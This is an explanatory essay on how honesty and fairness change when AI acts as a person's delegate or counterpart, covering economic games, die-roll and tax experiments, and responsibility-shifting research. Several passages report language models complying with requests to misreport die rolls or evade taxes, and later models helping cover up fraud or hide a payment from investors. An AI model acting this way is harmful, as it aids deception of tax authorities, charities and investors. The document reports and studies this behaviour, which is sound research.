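# How human honesty and fairness change when an AI is the delegate or the counterpart

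## The games that measure fairness and honesty, and the four roles an AI can take

Behavioural economists study honesty and fairness by having people play short games for real money. Usually all the players are human, but in a growing number of experiments an AI decides on a participant's behalf, plays against them, stands in for the person on the other side, or learns from the participant's choices. The same people can behave quite differently when an AI is involved than they do among themselves, and not always for the worse. This matters outside the laboratory because people already let software drive and invest for them, and developers build AI systems that infer what people want from what they do. If people act differently when a machine takes part, those developers may mistake how people treat machines for what people value.

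### Why the choices have to cost something

In economics, a person has social preferences if she cares about other people's payoffs as well as her own. In *Social Preferences*, a review of three decades of research, Fehr and Charness (2024) define this formally as having a utility function (a formula that ranks outcomes by how much someone wants them) that includes the material payoff of at least one other player. Someone who pays a dollar to make a rival two dollars poorer therefore has social preferences, as does someone who gives to a stranger. The term also covers a concern for fair shares, and reciprocity, which is the wish to answer kindness with kindness and hostility with hostility. *Why social preferences matter* distinguishes reciprocity from the cooperation of people who expect to deal with each other again, because a reciprocator responds even when she has nothing to gain.

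Asking people how fair they are is not much use, because they can give a flattering answer without giving anything up. Economists therefore study choices in which being generous means giving up money. A participant who gives a stranger 3 of her 10 dollars shows that she prefers this split to keeping all 10. Everyday generosity is harder to interpret, because a waiter may be kind for the tip and a colleague for a future favour. Experimenters usually address this by having participants meet only once and anonymously, so that nobody can build a reputation or expect a favour in return. Fehr and Charness regard this as a conservative strategy and concede that it may lose important aspects of social relations. It also doesn't completely isolate concern for others, because wanting to look decent, to themselves as well as to others, can make people generous too.

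Most of these games pay small sums. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), Japanese participants received 50 yen for taking part online and could earn at most 200 yen more from the game, about $1.80 at the time.

### Four games and a die

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum, say 10 dollars, and chooses how much of it to pass to a second player, who has no say. A dictator who cares only about their own earnings keeps all 10 dollars.

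In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of the 10 dollars, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If she accepts, each takes the agreed share, and if she rejects, both get nothing. A responder who wanted only money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible. A generous offer is harder to interpret than a dictator's gift, because the proposer may only fear rejection.

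The trust game adds the risk that a player who trusts another gets nothing back. In the version that Karpus and colleagues use, the first player can stop the game, which leaves both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then picks either 70 points each or 100 for herself and none for the first player. In the classic version, which *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* adapts, the first player sends any part of her money, the experimenter triples that amount, and the second player decides how much to send back.

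In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time, without knowing the other's choice. With the trust game's numbers, they get 70 each if both cooperate and 30 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Karpus and colleagues give the example of two cars approaching each other on a road narrowed by a broken-down truck. If both slow down, they pass safely. A driver who expects the other to slow down can gain by pushing on, but if both push on, both have to stop.

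Because none of these games tests honesty directly, researchers use a die-rolling task that Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) introduced in *Lies in Disguise*. The participant rolls a die in private and reports the number. A report of 1 to 5 earns that many Swiss francs, and a 6 earns nothing. Researchers can't tell whether any one participant lied, but they can detect lying across a group. If everyone tells the truth, each number makes up about a sixth of the reports and the average payout is about 2.50 francs, so a surplus of fives suggests that some participants lied. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tried to make it obvious that lying was safe. The experimenters stayed out of the room, and participants could roll as often as they liked, although only the first roll counted, so anyone who wanted to report a five could probably roll one eventually.

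*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with ten rolls, in which each report earns 1 to 6 cents, depending on the number reported. An honest player earns about 35 cents on average, and someone who reports ten sixes earns 60. Here the researchers do compare each participant's reports with the rolls. They class a participant as honest if the two always match, as a full cheat if all the reports are sixes, and as a partial cheat if the reports total more than the rolls but are not all sixes.

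The die-roll task measures honesty rather than social preferences. The extra money a player gets by lying comes from the experimenter, so, as *Incentives and cheating* points out, concern for others plays no part unless the player cares about the experimenter's budget. She may still avoid lying because she doesn't want to see herself, or have others see her, as dishonest. The website *Preferences for Truth-telling*, which documents how people behave in the task, compares it to a shopkeeper reporting her income to the tax authorities. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also ran a variant in which a second participant receives whatever part of 5 francs the first does not claim. A lie then takes money from another participant, so honesty and fairness both favor telling the truth.

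### A formula for disliking unequal shares

To compare people, or to compare one person across situations, it helps to have a number for how much unequal shares bother them. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a formula that supplies two. Write x for a player's own payoff and y for the other player's. Her utility is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

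The first bracket is the amount by which she is behind, or zero if she is not behind. The second is the amount by which she is ahead, or zero if she is not ahead. So α measures how much each dollar of being behind bothers her, and β measures how much each dollar of being ahead does. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α, because people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They also assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1. A player with β = 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar of her own to reduce her lead by a dollar, which they find very implausible. They set no upper limit on α.

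Take a responder in the ultimatum game over 10 dollars who receives an offer of s dollars, with s below 5. If she accepts, she has s, the proposer has 10 − s, and she is behind by 10 − 2s. Her utility is then s − α(10 − 2s). If she rejects, both players have nothing, nobody is ahead, and her utility is zero. She therefore rejects when s − α(10 − 2s) is negative, which rearranges to

s < 10α / (1 + 2α)

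A responder with α = 0 accepts any offer. With α = 0.5 she rejects anything below 2.50 dollars, and with α = 1 anything below 3.33 dollars. However large α becomes, the threshold stays below 5 dollars, because an even split leaves her no worse off than the proposer.

Generosity depends on β. A dictator who gives away a dollar cuts her lead by two, so giving is worth it to her only if β is above 0.5. In that case the formula has her give until the shares are equal, and with a lower β she gives nothing. Real people are less all-or-nothing than this, so Fehr and Schmidt suggest letting the discomfort rise more steeply the further ahead she is, which makes gifts between nothing and half possible.

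In the trust game, a choice also depends on what the player expects the other to do, which the formula leaves out. In the version with 30, 70 and 100 points, a first player whose α is zero should trust if she thinks the chance of a fair response is above 3 in 7, or about 43 percent. If her α is 0.5, being left with nothing while the other player gets 100 hurts more, so the chance must be above 2 in 3. Someone who declines to trust may therefore strongly dislike being cheated, or may just think it likely. We can't tell which from a single refusal, and the same ambiguity arises whenever people trust a machine less than a person.

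The formula also doesn't settle whose payoff y is, and for AI this gap may be the more important one. Fehr and Schmidt take y to be the payoff of the other participants, strangers who enter the laboratory as equals and get their roles at random. They add that whom people compare themselves with is ultimately an empirical question, and that social context and closeness probably affect the answer. When the proposer is a program, the answer is less obvious, because the program has no use for the money, though somebody behind it might.

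### Where the machine stands

In *We and It*, a review of 118 experiments on people and machines, Chugunova and Sele (2020) sort cases of shared decision-making by whether the human, the machine, or both jointly hold the authority to decide. For fairness and honesty, it is more useful to sort cases by the machine's place between the people involved, which gives four roles.

In one of the four roles, the AI acts on a person's behalf. When an investor sets a trading app to "cautious" and lets it buy and sell for her, the app is her delegate and she is its principal. The way she gives it orders is called the delegation interface. She might write explicit rules, supply example data, set a goal on a dial, or type instructions in ordinary language. These interfaces differ in how precisely she has to spell out what she wants, which can matter a good deal if what she wants is not quite honest.

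The AI can also be a person's counterpart, the other player in the game. Karpus and colleagues give the example of a cyclist who meets an automated vehicle in busy traffic and has to decide whether to yield or push through. If the cyclist pushes through, whether anyone loses depends on whether the vehicle has a beneficiary, a person who receives what the machine earns. The beneficiary could be a passenger in a hurry or the owner of a taxi firm. In an experiment, it may be another participant or the researcher, or there may be none, and participants do not always know which.

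An AI can also act for the human counterpart. A tenant who haggles over a rent set by her landlord's pricing software is dealing with a program, but if she gets the rent down, the landlord has less money. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement in an experiment where ChatGPT makes one participant's decision and both participants still live with the payoffs. This role can overlap with the previous one, since an automated taxi is also somebody's tool. The landlord's case differs because a particular person would otherwise have made the decision, and that person bears the result.

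Finally, the AI may learn from my choice. A music app, for example, picks the next song based on what a listener has played and skipped. The AI need not be a player in the game. Two people could divide 10 dollars while it only records the split, and the consequences would come later, perhaps for someone else, when it applies what it has learned. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) note in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that a recommender system's current suggestions also shape its users' later interests, so the listener's next choices partly depend on the app.

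The term "AI-mediated behaviour" covers human choices in all four situations. One product can fill two roles at once. For example, a chat assistant that drafts my reply to the landlord acts for me, and its maker may also train the next version on my corrections.

### Learning values from choices

Value learning means inferring what people want or value from their choices, judgements or feedback, so that an AI can act on it. It is useful because nobody can write down in advance everything a person would want from a machine, but people make choices all the time. Applied to these games, the method uses a player's choices to estimate her preferences. A responder who turns down 3 dollars out of 10 but takes 3.50 has an α between 0.75 and about 1.17, if the Fehr–Schmidt formula describes her correctly. A program with that estimate could bargain for her over 20 dollars, refusing 6 and accepting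 7, even though she has never faced either offer.

Predicting the new bargain from the observed one requires assuming that the responder's α stays the same from one occasion to the next. Value learning usually makes this assumption, whatever statistical model connects choices to values, because a choice can guide action in unfamiliar cases only if something that produced it stays the same. Economists rely on the same idea, and Fehr and Schmidt proposed testing it by estimating a person's parameters in one experiment and checking whether they fit her behaviour in other games. They had games between people in mind, so someone who builds a value learner also has to ask whether a responder who refuses 3 dollars from a person would refuse 3 dollars from a program.

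## Cheating through a machine and cheating towards a machine

The same doubt applies to honesty. A person who reports her own die rolls truthfully may still tell a machine to inflate them, and she may be less truthful when her report goes to a machine instead of a person. Researchers have studied the two cases separately, with quite different machines.

### Rules, example data and a dial

Köbis and colleagues studied cheating through a machine in 13 experiments, grouped into four studies. They recruited participants online, aimed to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, and registered their predictions in advance. The first two studies used the ten-roll die task, and every participant saw the same ten rolls on screen. The rolls added up to 35 out of a possible 60, so the most anyone could gain by lying was 25 cents.

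In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, each through a different interface.

Participants with the rule-based interface filled in a rule for each of the six possible rolls, stating what the program should report. To cheat, they had to write out the lie, for example that a 1 should be reported as a 6. Participants with the supervised-learning interface chose one of three sets of example data for the program to learn from. In one set the reports matched the rolls, in another they were sometimes higher, and in the third they were all sixes. Each set showed ten rolls but only five reports, so participants couldn't be quite sure what the program would learn from it. Participants with the goal-based interface set a dial with seven positions, running from "maximize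 accuracy" to "maximize profit". The dial determined a target total between 35 and 60, and the program altered the rolls until they added up to it.

Study 2 repeated this with 801 new participants, except that those in the three delegation groups could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, and the Study 2 figures below include only those who did.

| Who reports | What counted as honest | Share honest | 95% interval, Study 1 | 95% interval, Study 2 |
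|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Every report matches the roll | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| A program following rules | Every rule repeats the number rolled | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| A program trained on example data | Choosing the data in which reports match rolls | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| A program with a goal | Setting the dial to "maximize accuracy" | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

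Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would cheat more with the example data and the dial, because neither requires them to spell out the lie. The principal keeps plausible deniability because she can say she never asked for the wrongful act. That should make her less troubled by seeing herself, or being seen, as dishonest. They had not predicted the drop from 95 to 75 percent among people who wrote rules, and plausible deniability doesn't explain it, since someone who writes that a 1 should become a 6 has spelled out the lie.

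The four percentages were not all measured on the same scale. On the dial, only one of the seven positions counts as honest. If the positions are evenly spaced, a participant who moves the dial one notch away from accuracy gains about 4 cents and counts as cheating. Someone who set the dial at random would count as honest one time in seven, or about 14 percent of the time, which is close to the 15 percent that Köbis and colleagues observed. So their result doesn't show that only 15 percent of people wanted an honest report.

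Still, participants clearly did not set the dial at random. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated to the fullest extent. If they had chosen randomly among the six dishonest positions, about one in six would have done so. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they relabelled the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", and their main findings held when they compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories. The ranking of the interfaces therefore looks solid, but the size of the gaps between them depends partly on how responses are coded.

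The results were almost the same in Study 1, where nobody could choose whether to delegate, as in Study 2, where people could. This suggests that the Study 2 results didn't arise only because people who wanted to cheat chose to delegate. About half of the people in Study 2 delegated whichever interface they had, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more to do so with the vaguer interfaces.

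People seem to have understood what they were choosing, even though the interface was vague. When the researchers asked a separate group what a program would do after training on each of the three sets of example data, the most common answer was correct for every set. A participant who chose the data with only sixes could probably tell what she would get, and the interface let her get it without having to say she wanted it.

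A larger gap in Studies 1 and 2 is that nobody delegated to a person. A sales manager who tells her staff to maximize profit might invite just as much cheating as a participant who turns the dial. The two studies show that people cheat more through these interfaces than when they report for themselves, but not whether the increase requires a machine. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their discussion.

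### What people ask of a machine and of a person

People can write the same kind of instruction to a chatbot as to another person, so large language models make the missing comparison possible. In Study 3, 390 principals reported ten rolls themselves and also wrote two instructions, one for a human delegate and one for a chatbot. The order varied at random. Afterwards they stated what they had wanted each delegate to report for each roll, and the researchers used these answers to classify the instructions as honest, partial cheating or full cheating.

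About 25 percent of the instructions asked for some cheating, about the same share as in the rule-based groups and a far smaller share than with the example data or the dial. Principals did not ask for detectably more cheating from the chatbot than from the person (p = 0.12). Human raters who did not know which delegate an instruction was for classed 40 percent of the instructions as dishonest, but they saw no difference between the two sets either. Each principal wrote both instructions, so a wish to be consistent could have hidden a real difference.

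Study 4 replaced the die-roll task with a tax task. Participants first earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare their income. They paid a 35 percent tax on the income they declared, and the tax went to the Red Cross. Lying therefore took money from a charity that most participants said they supported. Each principal again declared her own income and wrote one instruction for a person and one for a chatbot.

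This time, principals wanted the chatbot to declare slightly less of their income than the human delegate, on average 82.9 percent compared with 85.0 percent. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001), and Köbis and colleagues point out that a shortfall of two percentage points can add up to a lot of money for a tax authority. But the gap appears only in what the principals said they had intended. Neither the human raters nor GPT-4 rated the instructions to the chatbot as more dishonest. The analysis excludes 257 of the 993 people recruited because their instructions made no sense for the task. Most had misunderstood it and, for instance, asked the delegate to apply the tax. Another 41 were probably bots.

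In written instructions, people ask for about as much cheating from a machine as from a person. They may treat the two differently when they don't have to write anything. In a supplementary experiment, principals chose a delegate based on its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest delegates, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Principals who choose this way don't have to ask for anything, so their choice is more like using the dial than writing instructions.

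### Who carries out a dishonest request

A principal can cheat through a delegate only if the delegate complies. To test who would comply, Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as human delegates in the die task. Each received four of the written instructions and could earn 5 cents for every report that matched what the principal had wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money. GPT-4 received the same instructions. The researchers told neither the people nor GPT-4 whether an instruction was originally meant for a human or a machine.

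When principals asked for honesty, nearly all delegates, human and AI, reported honestly. When a principal wanted the maximum from every roll (one wrote "please cheat for the maximum"), 42 percent of people complied, compared with 93 percent for GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the tax task, with 869 new human delegates, the figures were 26 percent and 61 percent. The wording of the requests doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-4 also complied with requests that principals had written for people, and many people refused requests written for the chatbot.

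The tax result looks different once we see what the delegates did instead of fully complying. When asked to declare nothing, they acted as follows.

| Delegate | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 4% | 61% |

GPT-4 declared the full income as often as people did, but many people declared only part of it, which GPT-4 hardly ever did. Some of these people may have been compromising between the principal's wishes and their own conscience. Others may have guessed wrong, since they earned their bonus by declaring roughly the amount the principal had in mind and had only a short text to go on. Either way, the gap between 26 and 61 percent makes people look more scrupulous than they were, at least if being scrupulous means declaring the full income.

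The 695 principals in the tax task wrote 1,390 instructions, and only 145 of those instructions, about one in ten, asked for full cheating. Out of every 100 instructions, people would carry out about three such requests and GPT-4 about six.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the difference to the moral burden of lying. A person who lies for someone else has to live with having lied, and the principal's gain does not make up for it, whereas a machine has no such burden and will comply unless its developers have trained or instructed it not to. They then gave the requests for full cheating to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. In the die task, Llama complied with 79 percent of the requests and the other models, including GPT-4 on a second run, with 98 percent. Compliance was generally lower in the tax task, at around 60 percent. Ending the principal's instruction with a line that explicitly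 forbade misreporting reduced compliance the most. General reminders about honesty did much less, except with GPT-4, which responded to every kind of warning in the die task.

From this, Köbis and colleagues argue that machine delegates will increase cheating even if people ask machines to cheat no more often than they ask other people. Anyone with an internet connection can now have a delegate, so there will be more dishonest requests, and more of them will succeed. They concede that machines may leave more evidence behind than people do. The argument also assumes that people want to delegate, but after trying all three ways of reporting, 74 percent of participants in both Study 3 and Study 4 said they would rather do such a task themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated. People may be more willing to delegate a real tax return, which is much more work than the minute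 or two it takes to report ten die rolls.

### Do newer models refuse?

The models in these experiments came out in 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times. Nobody seems to have repeated the die or tax task with 2026 models and published the results. Other tests suggest that the problem persists, although they put models in much more dramatic situations.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models in a simulated office, where they were told to protect a company's profits and then instructed to help cover up fraud and violent crime. Twelve of the models followed the criminal instructions in at least half of the runs, and seven did so systematically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 resisted. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet had gone along with nearly every request to lie about a die roll, so a model's compliance in the die task is a poor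 guide to what it will do when more is at stake. Köbis and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own results, because tax evasion breaks a well-known rule and may make models more cautious than a die roll does.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in newer models. In one simulation, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide from investors a payment to himself, but refused to falsify the board's minutes.

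The closest parallel to the dial is *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), which examines how language models respond to an ordinary business instruction to pursue profit. The models acknowledged the risks of a decision and then reasoned their way to permitting it, although nobody had told them to break any rule. In Studies 1 and 2, the researchers had fixed in advance how the program would respond to the dial, so a participant who turned it to full profit could roughly predict the result. But a manager who gives a language model a profit goal may get misconduct she never had in mind, which makes it harder to tell from the outcome what she wanted.

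### Lying to a machine

In the experiments so far, people could lie through a machine. *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018) tests whether people lie more when they report to a machine. Students in Zurich tossed a coin ten times at home and reported each result. A table showed which side won on each toss, and each win paid 2 Swiss francs, so a student could earn up to 20 francs (about 20 dollars), far more than in Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's die task. As in that task, the students were alone, so nobody could catch any of them lying.

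The researchers varied how the students reported their results. Some spoke to an experimenter in a Skype call without video, some typed to an experimenter in a Skype chat, and others filled in an online form. In a second round a year later, another group called an automated system that asked for the results in the experimenters' recorded voices. This group offers the cleanest comparison with the Skype call group, because both heard a human voice and answered aloud, and the only difference was whether somebody was listening.

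If everyone is honest, about half of the tosses win. To estimate cheating from the surplus, let p be the share of tosses reported as wins and m the share of losing tosses that students turned into wins. Assuming that nobody lies to their own disadvantage, p consists of the half that really won plus a fraction m of the half that lost:

p = 0.5 + 0.5m, so m = 2p − 1

A group that reports 62 percent wins has misreported 24 percent of its losing tosses. A few students who lied about every loss could produce the same figure as many who lied about one or two, so the figure doesn't show what share of students lied.

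| Students reported to | Wins reported, first round | Wins reported, second round | Losing tosses misreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, by voice | 53.5% | 54.0% | 7.0% and 8.0% |
| A person, by text | 55.9% | not run | 11.8% |
| An online form | 62.0% | 61.3% | 24.0% and 22.6% |
| An automated voice | not run | 60.1% | 20.2% |

Maréchal and colleagues sum this up as about three times more cheating with a machine. That figure comes from comparing the online form with the Skype call, which differ in whether a person is there and in whether the student speaks or types. The ratio is about 2.5 between the automated voice and the call, and about the same when all the groups are pooled. Cohn says "more than twice as likely" in an article for a general audience, which the University of Michigan School of Information summarises. Whether students spoke or typed made little difference, and the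 recorded human voice did not make them noticeably more honest than the form did.

Students who reported to a machine were also more likely to claim an improbable number of wins. Honest tossing produces eight or more wins only 5.5 percent of the time, but 20.9 percent of students who reported to a machine claimed that many, compared with 8.4 percent of those who reported to a person. Claims of six or seven wins, which are easier to believe, were about equally common in both groups. Maréchal and colleagues take this as a sign that people care what a listener thinks of them, even when the listener can't punish them. They also considered whether students who reported to a person were more afraid of getting caught. If so, students who dislike risk should have cheated less, especially when reporting to a person, but they found no such pattern.

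The machine groups differed from the others only in that no person received the students' reports as they made them. In every group, the experimenters greeted the students at the start, knew their names and paid them at the end from the research budget. A lie to the online form therefore cost the same people the same amount as a lie over the phone. The machines were also primitive by current standards. The first two rounds took place in 2013 and 2014, and neither the form nor the recorded voice could react to what a student said. The results may not carry over to a chatbot that comments on the number of wins a student reports.

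The researchers then asked whether dishonest people seek out machines. A new group of 380 students reported ten tosses on an online form and then chose whether to report another ten on the form or in a call. They split almost evenly, but for each additional win a student had claimed the first time, the chance of choosing the form was about 4 percentage points higher. Some students who claimed many wins were honest and lucky, so the link between actual cheating and choosing the form is probably stronger than this. Maréchal and colleagues suggest that companies could offer customers both channels and focus audits on those who avoid talking to a person.

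In Study 2 of Köbis and colleagues, an interface that made cheating easier did not lead more people to delegate. This is consistent with the Zurich result, where only half the students chose the machine, but dishonest students were more likely to choose it. Köbis and colleagues predicted a change in how many people would delegate, which is a separate question from whether dishonest people are more likely to do so.

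The evidence on lying to machines is more mixed than the two rounds in Zurich suggest. Maréchal and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Abeler and colleagues in 2014 and by Conrads and Lotz in 2015, that found no significant difference between reporting by telephone and by computer. They object that these studies changed both the presence of a person and the use of voice or text. The objection is fair if the studies are used to measure the effect of human presence, but it doesn't explain why they found no significant difference, because the comparison between the Skype call and the online form changes the same two things, and students who used the form cheated three times as much.

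The effect may also depend on what people think the machine can find out. The form in Zurich couldn't check anything, and the students knew it. Many machines in everyday use can, such as the software a tax office uses to compare a declaration with an employer's records. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) argues that people may regard machines as better than humans at spotting false statements, in which case they might lie less to a machine that verifies what they tell it. Simply being watched by a machine may also reduce cheating. Maréchal and colleagues mention a 2015 experiment by Hoffman and colleagues in which a humanlike robot that monitored the participants reduced cheating about as much as a human observer did.

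## How delegation weakens felt responsibility

Plausible deniability can't explain all of the extra cheating through machines, because people also cheated more when they had to give the machine an explicit rule for lying. Economists and psychologists have proposed several other ways a delegate can ease a person's conscience, mostly based on experiments with human delegates. These experiments are a useful baseline because any effect that also occurs with human delegates is not specific to AI.

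### Room for doubt

Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), asked whether people who share money in a dictator game really care about the outcome. Dictators chose between two options, and they were significantly less generous in versions where they could leave themselves or the recipient uncertain about how their choice related to the result. A dictator who simply wants the recipient to have a fair share gains nothing from that uncertainty, so some of the generosity in the ordinary game must have another source, such as not wanting to look or feel selfish.

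In one version, dictators could choose not to learn how their decision affected the other person. Finding out was free, yet they chose not to, and fair behaviour declined. Larson and Capra (2009), in a paper also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed this in a double-blind experiment, which in economics usually means that even the experimenters cannot tell who chose what. If that was true here, the dictators were probably protecting their opinion of themselves as well as their reputation.

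In another version, two dictators chose at the same time, and the selfish split went ahead only if both picked it. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, report that 65 percent of these dictators chose the selfish option, compared with 26 percent of those who decided alone. The sample was small, about 20 by their count. Either dictator could still guarantee the fair split by choosing it, but sharing the decision gave each a reason to think that their own selfish choice might not matter.

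### Blame that lands on the delegate

A delegate can also take the blame. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how much blame shifts to the delegate by letting the people who lost money punish those they held responsible. Each group of four had a dictator, a possible delegate and two receivers. The fair split gave everyone 5 points, and the unfair one gave the dictator and the delegate 9 each and the receivers 1 each. The dictator could choose a split or hand the choice to the delegate, who could not refuse it. Afterwards, one of the receivers could spend a point to take up to 7 points from the others. A point was worth 3 Swiss francs, about $2.40 at the time.

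In a separate version, the dictator could instead hand the choice to a computerised die that everyone knew would pick the unfair split 40 percent of the time. The table shows the average number of points receivers took away after an unfair split.

| Who chose the unfair split | Points taken from the dictator | Points taken from the other player |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator (who could have delegated to a person) | 4.27 | 0.75 |
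| A person, after the dictator delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The dictator (who could have delegated to the die) | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| The die, after the dictator delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Dictators who delegated to a person avoided more than two thirds of the punishment for an unfair split. Delegating to the die reduced the punishment much less. Accepting a 40 percent chance of an unfair split is also milder than choosing it outright, so even this smaller reduction doesn't prove that receivers blamed the die. Comparing the person with the die is more informative because human delegates also chose the unfair split 40 percent of the time, although the participants didn't know this. Dictators who delegated to a person lost less than half as many points as those who used the die.

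Dictators seem to have understood the advantage. When receivers could not punish anyone, 17 percent of dictators delegated to a person, compared with 56 percent when receivers could punish. Dictators who delegated earned an average of 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.73 for those who chose the unfair split themselves and 4.80 for those who chose the fair one. In a ten-round version, receivers did not become stricter with dictators who delegated, and the share of choices delegated rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five.

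These results are about avoiding punishment, though, and give less support to the idea that delegating eases the conscience. Without punishment, about two thirds of the dictators chose the unfair split themselves. If delegating had made them feel much better, more of them should have done it. The test is weak, because a delegate might pick the fair split, leaving the dictator with 4 fewer points.

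Bartling and Fischbacher also propose measuring a player's responsibility for an unfair outcome by how much her move raised its probability. In their main experiment, 39 percent of the groups ended up with the unfair split, so that is its probability before anyone moves. It rises to 40 percent once a dictator delegates and to 100 percent once the delegate picks the unfair split. The dictator accounts for about 1 of the 61 percentage points and so bears about 2 percent of the responsibility. Yet a quarter of the points that receivers took from the dictator and the delegate came from the dictator. The calculation uses what players did rather than what receivers expected them to do, which may account for part of the gap. Bartling and Fischbacher found that their measure still predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal payoffs or on reciprocity.

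The measure suggests that a delegate who has no choice should not protect the principal from blame, because the principal alone has settled the outcome. A 2011 experiment by Coffman, which Bartling and Fischbacher describe, contradicts this. A dictator could take up to 10 dollars from an intermediary, who then had to take at least that amount from the money meant for a recipient. If the dictator took all 10 dollars, the intermediary had nothing left to share, but an observer who could punish only the dictator still punished less than when the dictator kept the money directly. Software that does exactly what its user tells it to is in much the same position as the intermediary.

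### Hiring someone selfish

In Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), *Self-Interest through Delegation*, principals repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher summarise the explanation as a diffusion of responsibility, in which the principal feels less responsible and the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders. The principal can keep rehiring a stingy agent without ever setting the low amount himself.

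However, people who are happy to be selfish don't need an agent. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), principals could also choose between deciding and delegating, and those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did. Delegation may thus have opposite effects depending on who uses it and how. Hamman and colleagues' principals faced the decision repeatedly, so they could learn which agents would keep the most for them. The principals who picked delegates from their past die-roll reports, and preferred the dishonest ones, were closer to this situation. A principal who cannot select an agent in this way may do better for herself by keeping the decision.

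### How indirect harm looks from outside

Some harm looks less wrong simply because someone else carries it out. In one experiment in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009), 518 people judged a drug company whose cancer pill rose in price from $3 to $9. In one version the company raised the price itself, and in the others a smaller company did. Each participant read one version and rated how unethical the first company was, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very). Another 43 people read all the versions together.

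| What the drug company did | Average rating, read alone | Average rating, read side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the drug to a company that raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Did so knowing that the price would rise | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Paid a company to sell the drug at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People who read only one version were more lenient toward the first company whenever another company was involved, even if that other company was only following a contract. So uncertainty about what the first company knew or controlled cannot fully explain the leniency. People who saw the versions side by side excused the first company only when it might not have known about the price rise. In another experiment, people judged the company more harshly if they were told, before rating it, that it might have sold the drug to avoid bad publicity. Paharia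 and colleagues conclude that people don't spontaneously ask why someone would act through others, and that the leniency is a bias.

The principals in Köbis and colleagues' study each reported their own rolls and wrote to both delegates, so they may have been in a similar position to the people who read the versions side by side. This could have made them less lenient towards themselves than someone who only ever sees a chat window. But the drug ratings are judgements of a company, and people may judge themselves differently.

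There is less evidence about the person who acts. Paharia and colleagues recount a variant of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which participants directed someone else to give the electric shocks. Participants were even more willing to have the victim shocked this way than when they gave the shocks themselves. Milgram thought the intermediary reduced the strain on participants by creating psychological distance from the victim. "Moral distance" refers to this weakening of felt responsibility or concern when someone or something stands between a person and the effect of her choice.

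Paharia and colleagues also asked people how likely they would be to hire an underpaid cleaner. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average likelihood was 3.61 for paying an agency $6.50 an hour and 3.05 for paying the cleaner $7 an hour directly. This is only weak evidence that people feel better about underpaying through an agency, because the difference was marginally significant (p = 0.06) and could reflect the agency's lower price.

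Many of these ideas fit into Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement. Bandura holds that people normally reproach themselves for breaking their own standards, but can avoid this self-reproach. They might attribute the act to whoever gave the order, spread the responsibility over a group, play down the harm, or blame the victim. Köbis and colleagues consider the effects of their vaguer interfaces consistent with such theories. But Bandura's theory includes so many ways to avoid self-reproach that more cheating could always fit one of them, so cheating rates alone can't show which one people use.

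### What changes when the delegate is a machine

Kirchkamp and Strobel argue that sharing a decision with a machine should reduce people's sense of responsibility less than sharing it with another person does. Philosophers commonly hold that to be responsible, an agent must cause the outcome, choose freely and be able to consider the consequences, and some add that it must be capable of suffering from blame. A computer meets only the first condition. Kirchkamp and Strobel therefore expect people to feel more responsible and guiltier when they act selfishly together with a computer than with another person, and to be less inclined to be selfish.

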